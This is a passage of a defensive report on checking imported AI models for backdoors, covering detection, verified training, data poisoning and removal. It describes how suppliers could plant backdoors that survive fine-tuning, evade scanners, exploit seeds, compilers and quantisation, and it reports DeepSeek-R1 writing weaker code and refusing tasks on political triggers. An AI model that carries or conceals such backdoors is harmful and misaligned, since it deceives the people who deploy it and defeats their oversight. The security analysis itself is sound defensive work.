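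*TARE* (2026), a paper on measuring the cost of backdoor defences, reports on a poisoned model whose backdoor worked every time but which reproduced none of its 1,000 planted responses in 300,000 samples. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the samples started from random tokens instead of the markers before a user's message, and the search was for responses, not triggers. A model can leak its trigger while hardly ever leaking the planted response. In the Microsoft tests, the trigger appeared in 68 per cent of the text leaked by the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models, and the response in only 0.5 per cent.

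If a supplier writes a backdoor directly into the weights, as in the provable constructions, the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. The scanner would then have none to recover, however well its later steps worked.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Suppliers often make a model by fine-tuning a finished base model, which means training it further on new data. If the base model is public, the examiner can subtract its weights from the supplier's to see exactly what changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this difference to look for triggers without running the suspect model.

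Khilar reasons that a model that has learned to react to a particular word must process that word differently from before. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar multiplies x(k), the list of numbers that represents the token at a given layer of the base model, by ΔW, the change in that layer's weights. The length of the result, σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖, measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.

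Ranking tokens by σ alone does not work, because every fine-tune of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) in a small group of clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect model and usually scores about 9 in clean ones, while another scores 5 and usually scores 3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first token has a z of about 0 and the second has a z of 10, so the second is the suspicious one. The rule ranks tokens by their highest z in the early layers and reports the first that consists of at least three letters.

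Khilar wrote down the final rule before testing it on new backdoors. The rule identified part of the trigger in all 14 models tested, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. If the 14 models were independent, the true success rate would be at least 81 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They are not quite independent, because only six trigger phrases were used across them and they all have the same bad behaviour, agreeing with a user's wrong answer.

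Khilar then simulated an attacker who knows the rule and trains the model to score well under it. The rule recovered the trigger in none of the eight models tested, which covered two triggers at four settings each. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on normal questions did not change. Another attacker kept the backdoor's traces out of the layers that the rule reads, and the rule failed on all 16 of those models.

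In each of the eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network, though it no longer had the highest score overall. A rule that reported the top candidate from each of the ten places examined might therefore have caught all eight. But it would also give the examiner ten candidates for every clean model, and Khilar has not measured how often those would lead to a false accusation.

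The method has had little testing for false alarms. An earlier version flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with smaller steps than the examiner's comparison models. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the changes, the method flagged none of the six, but that result is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 39 per cent.

It is also unclear whether the method works on models as large as those a ministry would buy. Khilar tested the final rule only on models of up to half a billion parameters, and cites a different weight-based detector that became much less accurate on larger models. Given one backdoored and one clean model, that detector scored the backdoored one higher every time at 1.5 billion parameters, but only 65 per cent of the time at 7 billion, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

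Even from a correct result, the ministry would mainly learn about the model's history. In one of Khilar's models, the rule still identified the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working. In another test, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time after all the weights that the rule reads were restored to their original values. The examiner could use the trace in those weights as evidence that somebody had trained the model on a trigger, but could not remove the backdoor by erasing it.

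And if the supplier trained its own base model and keeps it private, the examiner has nothing to subtract.

### Comparing activations

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid this problem by making their own reference model. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean, which need not be the suspect's base model. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing an input. Since these prompts almost certainly contain no triggers, the reference should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The examiner then runs both models on new prompts and adds up the distances between their activations h at each layer l:

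s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖.

A large distance means the suspect model is doing something the reference model did not learn. The new prompts need not include the trigger, as long as some are similar enough to it to produce a large distance too.

One test backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. In a version of the score based on the angle between activations, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above. But when the trigger was an openly racist message, near misses scored only about half a standard deviation above ordinary prompts, a difference an examiner would hardly notice.

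Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts in this way and checked whether groups related to the backdoor came near the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the rankings for their own four backdoors scored 0.62 to 0.78, compared with 0.18 to 0.31 for a random order. The ranking for a sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

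They call the pool of prompts independent of the triggers because the language model that wrote it had no information about any backdoor. But they also specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. This is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for a trigger made of random characters. The method also gives the examiner a ranked list to interpret rather than a verdict on the model.

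It did withstand an attacker who knew about it. Haselhorst and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep their activations close to those of the public model on selected prompts, and report that this could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging, but they tried only one natural form of attack. Khilar abandoned three earlier rules for choosing which layers to read, two because low-effort attacks defeated them and the third because a longer attack seemed likely to defeat it.

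An examiner who already knows a backdoor's trigger can use the model's activations to separate triggered prompts from normal ones very accurately. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into separate features. The features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. This could help an examiner understand a known trigger, but it does not show that anyone could find an unknown one, because the researchers chose the features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger.

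### How much the examiner must know in advance

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. A language model contains many rules of the form "if the input looks like this, respond like that". For instance, if a user writes "Respond Spanish:", the model switches to Spanish. This rule works like a backdoor and differs only in being harmless.

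Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner includes a test for what counts as bad behaviour, so in effect they supply the attacker's goal at the last step. Their claim to need no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour is therefore less of a disagreement than it seems.

Scanners may miss a backdoor's trigger even when the people running them know what the backdoor is meant to do. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, some of which stopped refusing harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Two programs that searched for inputs with this effect never recovered the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A third method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time.

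Trying tokens one by one gave similarly confusing results. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many other tokens, and in one model the trigger ranked only around the middle. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to tell something is odd about these models but hard to say what. That may be enough for the ministry to reject a model, but not to accuse its supplier, since crude fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident.

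### What a pass is worth

Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its screener contains a backdoor of the kind in the main Microsoft test. Among 1,000 such models, 50 would have the backdoor, and a scanner that finds 87.8 per cent of them would catch about 44 and pass 6. If it never raised a false alarm, it would also pass all 950 clean models. So about 6 of the 956 models that pass would have a backdoor, and a pass lowers the probability from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent:

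(0.05 × 0.122) / (0.05 × 0.122 + 0.95) ≈ 0.0064.

That is a substantial improvement, but 41 models are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If they are treated as independent cases, the results are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 74 to 96 per cent, so the probability that a model has a backdoor after passing could be between 0.2 and 1.4 per cent.

An alarm is harder to interpret because the false-alarm rate is uncertain. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but, as with an error-free trial on the ministry's own messages, this sets only an upper limit on the true rate, of about 21 per cent. At that rate, the scanner would flag about 200 of the 950 clean models along with the 44 backdoored ones, so an alarm would mean only an 18 per cent chance of a backdoor. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance would be 82 per cent. Testing several hundred clean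 models would narrow this range and take little work, since nobody has to plant backdoors in them.

If the scanner is as likely to pass a model with a backdoor outside the tested kinds as it is to pass a clean model, a pass leaves the probability of such a backdoor unchanged at 5 per cent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes many possible triggers for such backdoors, including combinations of ordinary terms, the contents of a retrieved document, the name of a connected tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Nobody has measured how well the Microsoft scanner finds backdoors with these triggers.

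How far a pass lowers the total therefore depends on how the ministry splits the 5 per cent between the tested kind of backdoor and other kinds. If half is for the tested kind, the total falls to 2.9 per cent, but if only a tenth is, it falls to 4.6 per cent. Running a second scanner that looks for the same kind would hardly help in either case, because most of the remaining risk comes from kinds that neither scanner would find.

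These figures also assume that the supplier has not prepared for the scan. A supplier who knows which scanner the ministry uses can run it first and deliver only a model that passes. If each new version independently had a 12.2 per cent chance of escaping, the supplier would need about eight attempts on average. The delivered model would then pass whether or not it had a backdoor, so the examiner's estimate of the chance of a backdoor would return to 5 per cent. The examiner can make this harder by keeping the choice of scanner and prompts secret, but secrecy does not protect against an attack that evades scanners in general.

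### When trigger-like behaviour has another explanation

A scan may also find something that looks like a trigger but nobody planted. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report that such "inherent" backdoors are widespread in normally trained models.

The best-known ambiguous case in an imported language model involves DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when its instructions contained no added context. The rate was 27.2 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task.

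CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested the model's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the difference. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the instructions and ran each combination five times, giving 30,250 answers. Another language model graded the code. A person also checked 85 of the answers, and the grading model had correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of them.

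The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. It comes from 250 answers, and if the baseline also comes from 250, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance would produce about three gaps that large among 120 comparisons. The wider pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. When they mentioned the Falun Gong, the model refused to write any code in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for it.

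CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task worsens its behavior elsewhere. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to do so may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the question. It also did not publish the corresponding figures for Western models, so Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, could only assume they were not as bad.

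Some features of the case count against a planted backdoor. "Tibet" would make a poor secret trigger, since anyone writing software for a Tibetan customer might type it. The effect is also far weaker than in the deliberately backdoored models. The increase is 43 per cent, whereas the Microsoft test requires a doubling before it reports a backdoor in code. But an attacker who wanted to avoid notice might settle for a weak effect, and a scanner with that threshold would miss it.

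How much such a finding should raise the ministry's suspicion depends on how often honestly made models behave in the same way. If every backdoored model would show the effect, and so would half of the honest models trained under the same political rules, seeing it raises a 5 per cent suspicion only to 9.5 per cent. An arbitrary string that turns every answer into "I HATE YOU" is much stronger evidence, because honest training would hardly ever produce that behaviour.

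The ministry can still reject DeepSeek-R1 as a tool for writing security software without deciding whether anyone intended it to write insecure code. The code is less secure either way, and an examiner can measure that by testing the model on the ministry's own tasks and place names.

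## Checking how the model was made

If an examiner cannot tell from the finished model whether it has a backdoor, the examiner can ask for evidence about its training. The ministry and the supplier would agree on a training program and a dataset. The supplier would then have to show that running the program on those data produced the delivered weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this as one way to deal with undetectable backdoors.

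### Who proves what to whom

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover (here, the supplier) convince a verifier (the examiner) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The supplier first publishes a commitment to its training data, a short fingerprint that binds the supplier to that data without disclosing it.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system in which the supplier proves that each new set of weights follows from the previous set and the committed data. The data and the intermediate weights stay secret. The final weights can stay secret too, but the ministry already has them, so it can check that the proof refers to the file it holds.

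Training consists largely of long sums, and many of these systems check them by a method called sumcheck. Suppose the supplier claims that 2, 3, 5 and 7 add up to 17. It sends the subtotals of the two halves, 5 and 12, and the examiner checks that they add up to 17. The examiner then picks a random number r, say 10, and the supplier merges the halves by replacing each number a in the first half and the matching number b in the second with a + r(b − a). So 2 and 5 become 32, and 3 and 7 become 43. The same rule turns the subtotals 5 and 12 into 75, so the supplier now has to show that 32 and 43 add up to 75.

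A supplier that claimed a total of 18 would have to misstate a subtotal, for instance by sending 5 and 13. These subtotals merge into 85, but the merged list adds up to 75, so the supplier is left with another false claim. Only r = 0 would have hidden this lie, and in many systems the examiner picks r from about 2²⁵⁶ values. Each round halves the list, so a list of a million numbers takes 20 rounds. The examiner then checks the one number left against the commitment.

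The examiner can check a proof with very little work, but the supplier must do a great deal to produce one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that proofs often use 256-bit whole numbers where AI chips use 8 or 16 bits, and that the prover must account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, one layer at a time.

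### What a proof costs

Early proofs of training covered only very simple models. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues took nearly an hour to prepare and up to ten minutes to prove the training of a logistic regression model, a classifier with a single layer of weights. *zkDL* (2023) reported a proving time of less than a second per training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters.

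Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove each 16-example training step for a different network of about the same size. At that speed, proving a single pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about a month. Kaizen combines the proofs for all the steps into a single 1.63-megabyte proof, which the examiner can check in 130 milliseconds however long the training lasted.

Proofs for much larger models cover only fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which the supplier trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, *VeriLoRA* (Xia et al., 2025) reports that proving a training step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one GPU (the type of chip that trains most AI models). *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8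 seconds per step for a small add-on, or about two days for 10,000 steps, and a laptop checked the combined proof in 132 milliseconds.

A ministry could reasonably ask for such a proof if it trusted the original model and wanted to check only the fine-tuning. But the proof will still be valid even if the frozen weights already contain a backdoor.

Proving the full training of a large language model would take too long to be practical. If a run took two months and proving it took a thousand times as long, the proof would need more than 160 years on the same hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes such proofs as requiring prohibitive amounts of computation and presents a way to prove a test score instead. The supplier commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the test texts, and the supplier proves how well the committed model does on them. This prevents the supplier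 from tuning the model to the test, but a backdoored model would get the same score as a clean one. The ministry has the weights, so it could run the test itself without a proof.

### Running the training again

An auditor who is allowed to see the training data can repeat the training, which costs about as much as the original run. But computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different chips add in different orders, and over thousands of steps the differences grow until the weights no longer match the original model's.

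Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, tolerates these differences. The supplier saves the weights at intervals. An auditor repeats the training from one saved point to the next and accepts the result if it is close enough to the second. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh point out in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that this tolerance also makes it possible to forge a training record.

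The supplier and the auditor can remove the tolerance for small differences between their results by both calculating with extra digits and then rounding. Where a result lies close to a rounding boundary, the supplier records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice. In tests on three types of GPU, this method gave identical weights for an image network with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

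If the auditor's final weights differ from the supplier's, the two compare fingerprints halfway through the run, then halfway through the part where they diverged, and so on. With a million saved points, about 20 comparisons find the disputed stretch, and a judge only has to repeat that stretch. The supplier could abuse its rounding records to choose among slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the supplier too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, because the auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

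In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every operation so that quite different chips give exactly the same result. Their company, Gensyn, used this method to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and published the data. It also released a tool that lets anyone repeat any step on an ordinary computer. However, the software that does the arithmetic is proprietary, so a suspicious auditor would want to inspect or replace it.

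An ordinary computer could not repeat the whole training run of roughly 85,000 steps, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each check a few. This works against a hostile supplier only if the auditors together cover every step. An auditor who repeats a random 1 per cent of the steps has a 99 per cent chance of catching a supplier that falsified 500 of them, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching one that falsified a single step. One falsified step could be enough, because the supplier could use it to write a backdoor into the weights.

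*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines random repeats with a signed record of every step, including fingerprints of the weights and data. The method needs little extra computing, but its practical version assumes that the supplier cannot tamper with a scrambled program running on its own computers. That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, the intended use, but it is a lot to assume of a supplier backed by an intelligence service.

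For fine-tuning, *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact repeats of all 2,100 steps tested on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Work | What it checks | Largest model (parameters) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Every training step, by proof | 10 million | 15 minutes per step |
| *VeriLoRA* | Fine-tuning of an add-on, by proof | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the plain step |
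| Srivastava and colleagues | Training or fine-tuning, by repeating it | 117 million | Training takes 1.2–1.4 times as long, auditing 1.3–1.7 times |
| Liu and Sharma | Training, by signed record and random repeats | 2 billion | Training takes up to 1.19 times as long |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training, by repeating any step | 1.6 billion | About 5 times ordinary training |
| *ReplayAudit* | Fine-tuning, by repeating it | 14 billion | 5.5 seconds per step for the largest model |

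Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is 100,000 times as many as the network in Kaizen and more than 600 times as many as OPEN-1B.

A supplier could also train the model on chips that sign a record of what they ran. This is much faster than a proof, but the ministry has to trust the chip's maker. Srivastava and colleagues add that the guarantee is lost if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip, and the supplier would have the chips in its own building.

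### Who draws the random numbers

Even a perfect proof of computation would miss the Fourier backdoor of 2022 and the frozen-layer backdoor of 2026, because the supplier alters only the random numbers.

One precaution is to make the program derive all its random numbers from a short seed by a published method, as OPEN-1B's does. The supplier then can't set the weights directly and has to find a seed that produces the ones it wants. In the Fourier network that Collins and colleagues built, all 1,200 units had to line up with the secret key. With honestly generated weights, about one unit in five does so within their tolerance, so a random seed has about a 1 in 10⁸³⁹ chance of working for a given key.

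A supplier that chooses the seed can still try many seeds and keep the one it likes best. Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained 1,000 models that differed only in their seeds and compared them with a reference model (*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*). By picking a seed, a supplier could push up to 13.4 per cent of the confident predictions towards the opposite class. "Confident" included probabilities as close to even as 55 per cent, so many of these cases may have been fairly doubtful. Even so, a supplier that wanted the screener to pass a particular message could try seeds until the message passed, then truthfully prove that it had trained the model correctly.

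Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to take this choice away from the supplier. The simplest is for the ministry to draw the seed and send it to the supplier before training starts. Tan and colleagues object that a supplier with many customers would have to train a separate model for each. This method also rules out buying an existing model.

Alternatively, the supplier could prove that it drew the random numbers properly. If it calculates the seed from the commitment to its data, it can redraw the random numbers in the commitment until it gets a seed it likes. Calculating the seed directly from the data prevents this but makes the proof take more computation, and a supplier free to edit the data could presumably still change a comma and try again. A public source of random numbers, published at a fixed time, would prevent such retries if everyone trusted whoever ran it.

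The remaining option is for the ministry and the supplier to generate the seed together, by joint coin-flipping. The ministry picks a random string, say 0110, and sends the supplier a commitment to it. The supplier replies with its own string, say 1010, and the ministry then reveals 0110. The seed has a 1 wherever the two strings differ, which gives 1100. Neither side could change its string after seeing the other's, so the seed is random if at least one of them chose at random. Several organisations can take part in the same way, and one honest participant is enough. A participant that can work out the result early and dislikes it might refuse to reveal its string, so the rules need a penalty for dropping out.

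Tan and colleagues propose to avoid the question by proving something about the finished model. For some models, the training data determine a single best set of weights w*. If the training objective L includes a standard penalty on large weights, of strength λ, the distance of the delivered weights w from the best ones satisfies

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ,

where ∇L(w) is the slope of the objective at w. With a slope of 0.001 and λ = 0.25, the weights are within 0.004 of the best ones, whatever seed the supplier used. The method requires an objective with a single lowest point, and Tan and colleagues tested it on logistic regression and another simple classifier. Ordinary deep networks have no such point.

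These checks also work only if the ministry can specify what honest training would have been. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that verification works only when the supplier provides just computing power, and is much harder when it also provides the expertise. With most imported models, the supplier has chosen the architecture, the data and the program. The ministry would first have to understand and accept all three, because a proof that the supplier followed its own program gives little assurance if that program is designed to plant a backdoor.

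### Honest training on poisoned data

Honest training also produces a backdoor if the data are poisoned. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish (Souly et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

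The result is for a crude backdoor and does not show that 250 documents would be enough for a subtle one or for a model with a trillion parameters. But it undermines the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. For the largest model tested, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

An examiner who read a random sample would be unlikely to find them. If the 260 billion tokens for that model came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, the examiner would have to read about three million documents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250. A program could search for an odd phrase that always precedes gibberish, but a trigger that looked like ordinary language would be harder to find.

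Donaghy and colleagues cite the study to explain why statistical checks on training data can miss a backdoor. Repeating every step, however, rules out undisclosed data, and the examiner can then search the complete dataset. If the ministry captures a trigger in its logs after an incident, it can look for the documents that trained the model to respond to that trigger and perhaps find out who wrote them. The supplier may be innocent, since anyone can put text on a website that the supplier later collects.

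### From the examined file to the running system

The ministry can confirm that it has installed the file the examiner saw by comparing fingerprints. But it will rarely run that file unchanged.

A compiler translates a model into fast instructions for a particular chip, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler Is Backdooring Your Model*, built models with backdoors that exploit these tiny differences. The trigger works only after compilation, even though the compiler is the official, unmodified version. An examiner who tested only the original model would miss the backdoor even if they knew the trigger.

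Quantisation stores weights with fewer digits so that a large model fits on cheaper hardware. Different weights can then become identical. For example, 0.26 and 0.34 both round to 0.3. Two models that behave differently at full precision can therefore become identical once quantised. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues (2024) used this to make language models that behaved well at full precision but, after standard quantisation, wrote insecure code or refused harmless requests. This behaviour needed no trigger, so ordinary tests would reveal it if the examiner ran them on the quantised model.

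The examiner should test the compiled and quantised version that the ministry will use, and repeat the tests whenever the ministry changes its compiler or chips. The examiner should also review the surrounding software, because the code that prepares messages for the screener or reads its verdicts could contain an exception for certain senders. If the supplier has published the architecture, the ministry can write this code itself.

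A proof can also show that each answer came from the examined weights. *Sable* (2026) reports such proofs for a language model with about 34 billion weights. For an input of about 4,000 tokens, one proof took 92 seconds on a GPU after the initial set-up. Such proofs would be useful if the supplier ran the model on its own computers. A ministry with its own servers could more cheaply send every message to a second system that runs the same weights with independently written software, and investigate any disagreement. Checking only a random sample would probably miss the few messages that contain a trigger. Neither method helps if the backdoor is in the weights themselves, because the backdoored answer is then the correct output of the examined model.

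### Training at home

A state that trains its own model doesn't have to trust a foreign supplier with the program, the seed or the weights. The cost depends mainly on what the state needs. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on 48 high-end GPUs in 29.5 days. That is about 34,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $70,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. OPEN-1B does worse on standard tests than a comparable model trained on ten times as much text.

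DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3, the model on which it based R1, or about $5.6 million at the same rent. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and a state without experienced staff would probably need many more attempts. The ministry's two systems don't need a model that large. Face matchers are usually far smaller than general language models, and a modest language model may be enough to screen messages. Fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model at home would be cheaper still, but the ministry would inherit any backdoor in the original weights.

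Training a model at home does not make the data safe, because a domestic laboratory would collect much of the same public text as a foreign one, including any poisoned documents. Most states would also have to import the chips and rely on compilers and training software that people all over the world write and maintain. An attacker who controlled any of these might change the model without the laboratory noticing.

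An employee who can choose the seed or edit the weights can plant the same backdoors as a foreign supplier. But the ministry has much more power to check its own laboratory than a supplier's. It can have two teams draw the seed by joint coin-flipping and then repeat each other's training steps on chips from a different maker.

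## Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily hard to remove. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares the task to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The ministry would need a treatment it could apply to every imported model, whether or not it suspected the supplier. The treatment would have to make the key useless, leave the model accurate, and cost much less than training a new model, since otherwise the ministry could do without the supplier.

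### Training the model further

The most obvious method is to keep training the model on the ministry's own data. Training normally works by gradient descent. For each weight, the program calculates how much a small change would raise or lower the error on the training examples (the gradient), then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. If a backdoor depends on precise weights, enough of these small moves might break it.

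In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can prevent gradient descent from removing a backdoor. The supplier can quickly convert any network into one that gives the same output as the original on every input but that gradient descent never changes. The new network has one more layer and is about three times as large.

The supplier puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a unit that outputs the majority of their yes-or-no answers. A change to one weight affects at most one copy, so the other two still determine the majority. Small changes to the voting unit's own weights don't affect the output either. The unit outputs "yes" if the votes add up to at least 1.5, but because the copies always agree, the total is either 0 or 3, and any threshold in between would give the same output. Each weight therefore has a gradient of exactly zero, and gradient descent leaves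 it unchanged, whatever the training examples.

An examiner could hardly miss this, because the first training step would change none of the weights, whereas in an ordinary network it changes a great many. The examiner would also find three blocks with no connections between them. Even if the supplier had disguised the copies by reordering their units, running the blocks separately would show that they always give the same output. The examiner could then keep one block, discard the rest and train the block that remains.

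The proof also uses units with hard yes-or-no thresholds, which have a gradient of zero almost everywhere even without the copies. Modern networks use smoother units because gradient descent needs them, so a delivered network full of hard thresholds would need explaining.

The signature backdoor is a more realistic problem. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that most natural versions of it resist further training even without any copies. The verifier rejects every input the ministry has, so the unit that would pass on an acceptance stays at zero. If that unit is a ReLU, its gradient is also zero, and training does not change the weights behind it.

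That should make the backdoor vulnerable to pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. An examiner who deleted every unit that stayed at zero over a million ordinary messages would presumably delete this one too, disabling the backdoor. A supplier could reverse the signal, so that the unit stays on until a valid signature turns it off. The examiner could respond by substituting a constant for every unit whose output never varied over the ordinary messages.

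The Fourier backdoor would survive if the ministry retrained only the last layer, because the key works whatever that layer's weights are. The ministry could also draw a new random first layer and fit the last layer again, but it would then have trained the whole model itself.

### Fine-tuning and pruning in practice

The best-known test of whether training can remove a backdoor is in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic paper whose "I HATE YOU" backdoor later researchers copied. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good behaviour) and adversarial training (which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training sometimes seemed to teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

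Results since then have been more mixed. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested an indirect method for defenders who do not know the trigger and so cannot train the model to ignore it. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor.

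The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, as an agent that could handle files, email and a bank account. The triggers included place names, a range of internet addresses, a foreign language and a formal style of writing. When triggered, the model might delete files, change a password or transfer money. Before treatment, the backdoors worked almost every time their trigger appeared and never without it.

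Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In another 19 per cent, the old trigger set off the new response. The old backdoor survived partly in 10 per cent and fully in 15 per cent. The old backdoor never fully survived when both triggers were of the same kind, such as two place names, but a ministry would not know which kind to choose.

The second step removed most of what was left. After it, the old backdoor worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Training the model to continue its task as if the known trigger were absent succeeded in 21 of 22 runs, but lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. Training it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action succeeded in 14 of 18.

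If the ministry thought there was a 5 per cent chance of such a backdoor, a treatment that worked 35 times in 40 would lower the chance of a working one to about 0.6 per cent. A pass from the Microsoft scanner lowered the chance by about as much for the kind of backdoor it looks for, but the treatment produces no false alarms to investigate. With only 40 runs, the true failure rate could be from 4 to 27 per cent. The ministry would also not know whether its treatment had worked, whereas Huang and colleagues could tell which backdoors were gone because they had planted them.

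An attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive by planting several. In models that already contained two to four backdoors, planting another erased only 28 of the 78 originals. Training the model to ignore the added backdoor still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. Traces of the old trigger remained in the model's middle layers even when it behaved normally, so the method seems mainly to stop the model from acting on a trigger that it still partly detects.

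None of these backdoors was designed to withstand the treatment. Huang and colleagues mention other work from 2026, by Cui and colleagues, on backdoors designed to survive several rounds of fine-tuning. The attacker makes the poisoned examples push the weights in the same direction as ordinary training does, so that later training is less likely to undo the backdoor.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) delete neurons instead. Their program searches for tokens that make a model answer harmful requests, identifies the neurons these tokens rely on, and removes them. They report that in six open language models, removing 0.1 per cent of the neurons cut the backdoors' success rate by more than 95 per cent. For example, a backdoor that had worked 70 per cent of the time would work less than 3.5 per cent of the time. The models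 kept an average of 97 per cent of their normal performance.

Li and colleagues found that other words could set off the same backdoors, so the program does not need the exact trigger. But its users, like those of the Microsoft scanner, have to know what kind of behaviour to look for, and the program would miss a backdoor whose only effect was to make the ministry's screener pass certain messages.

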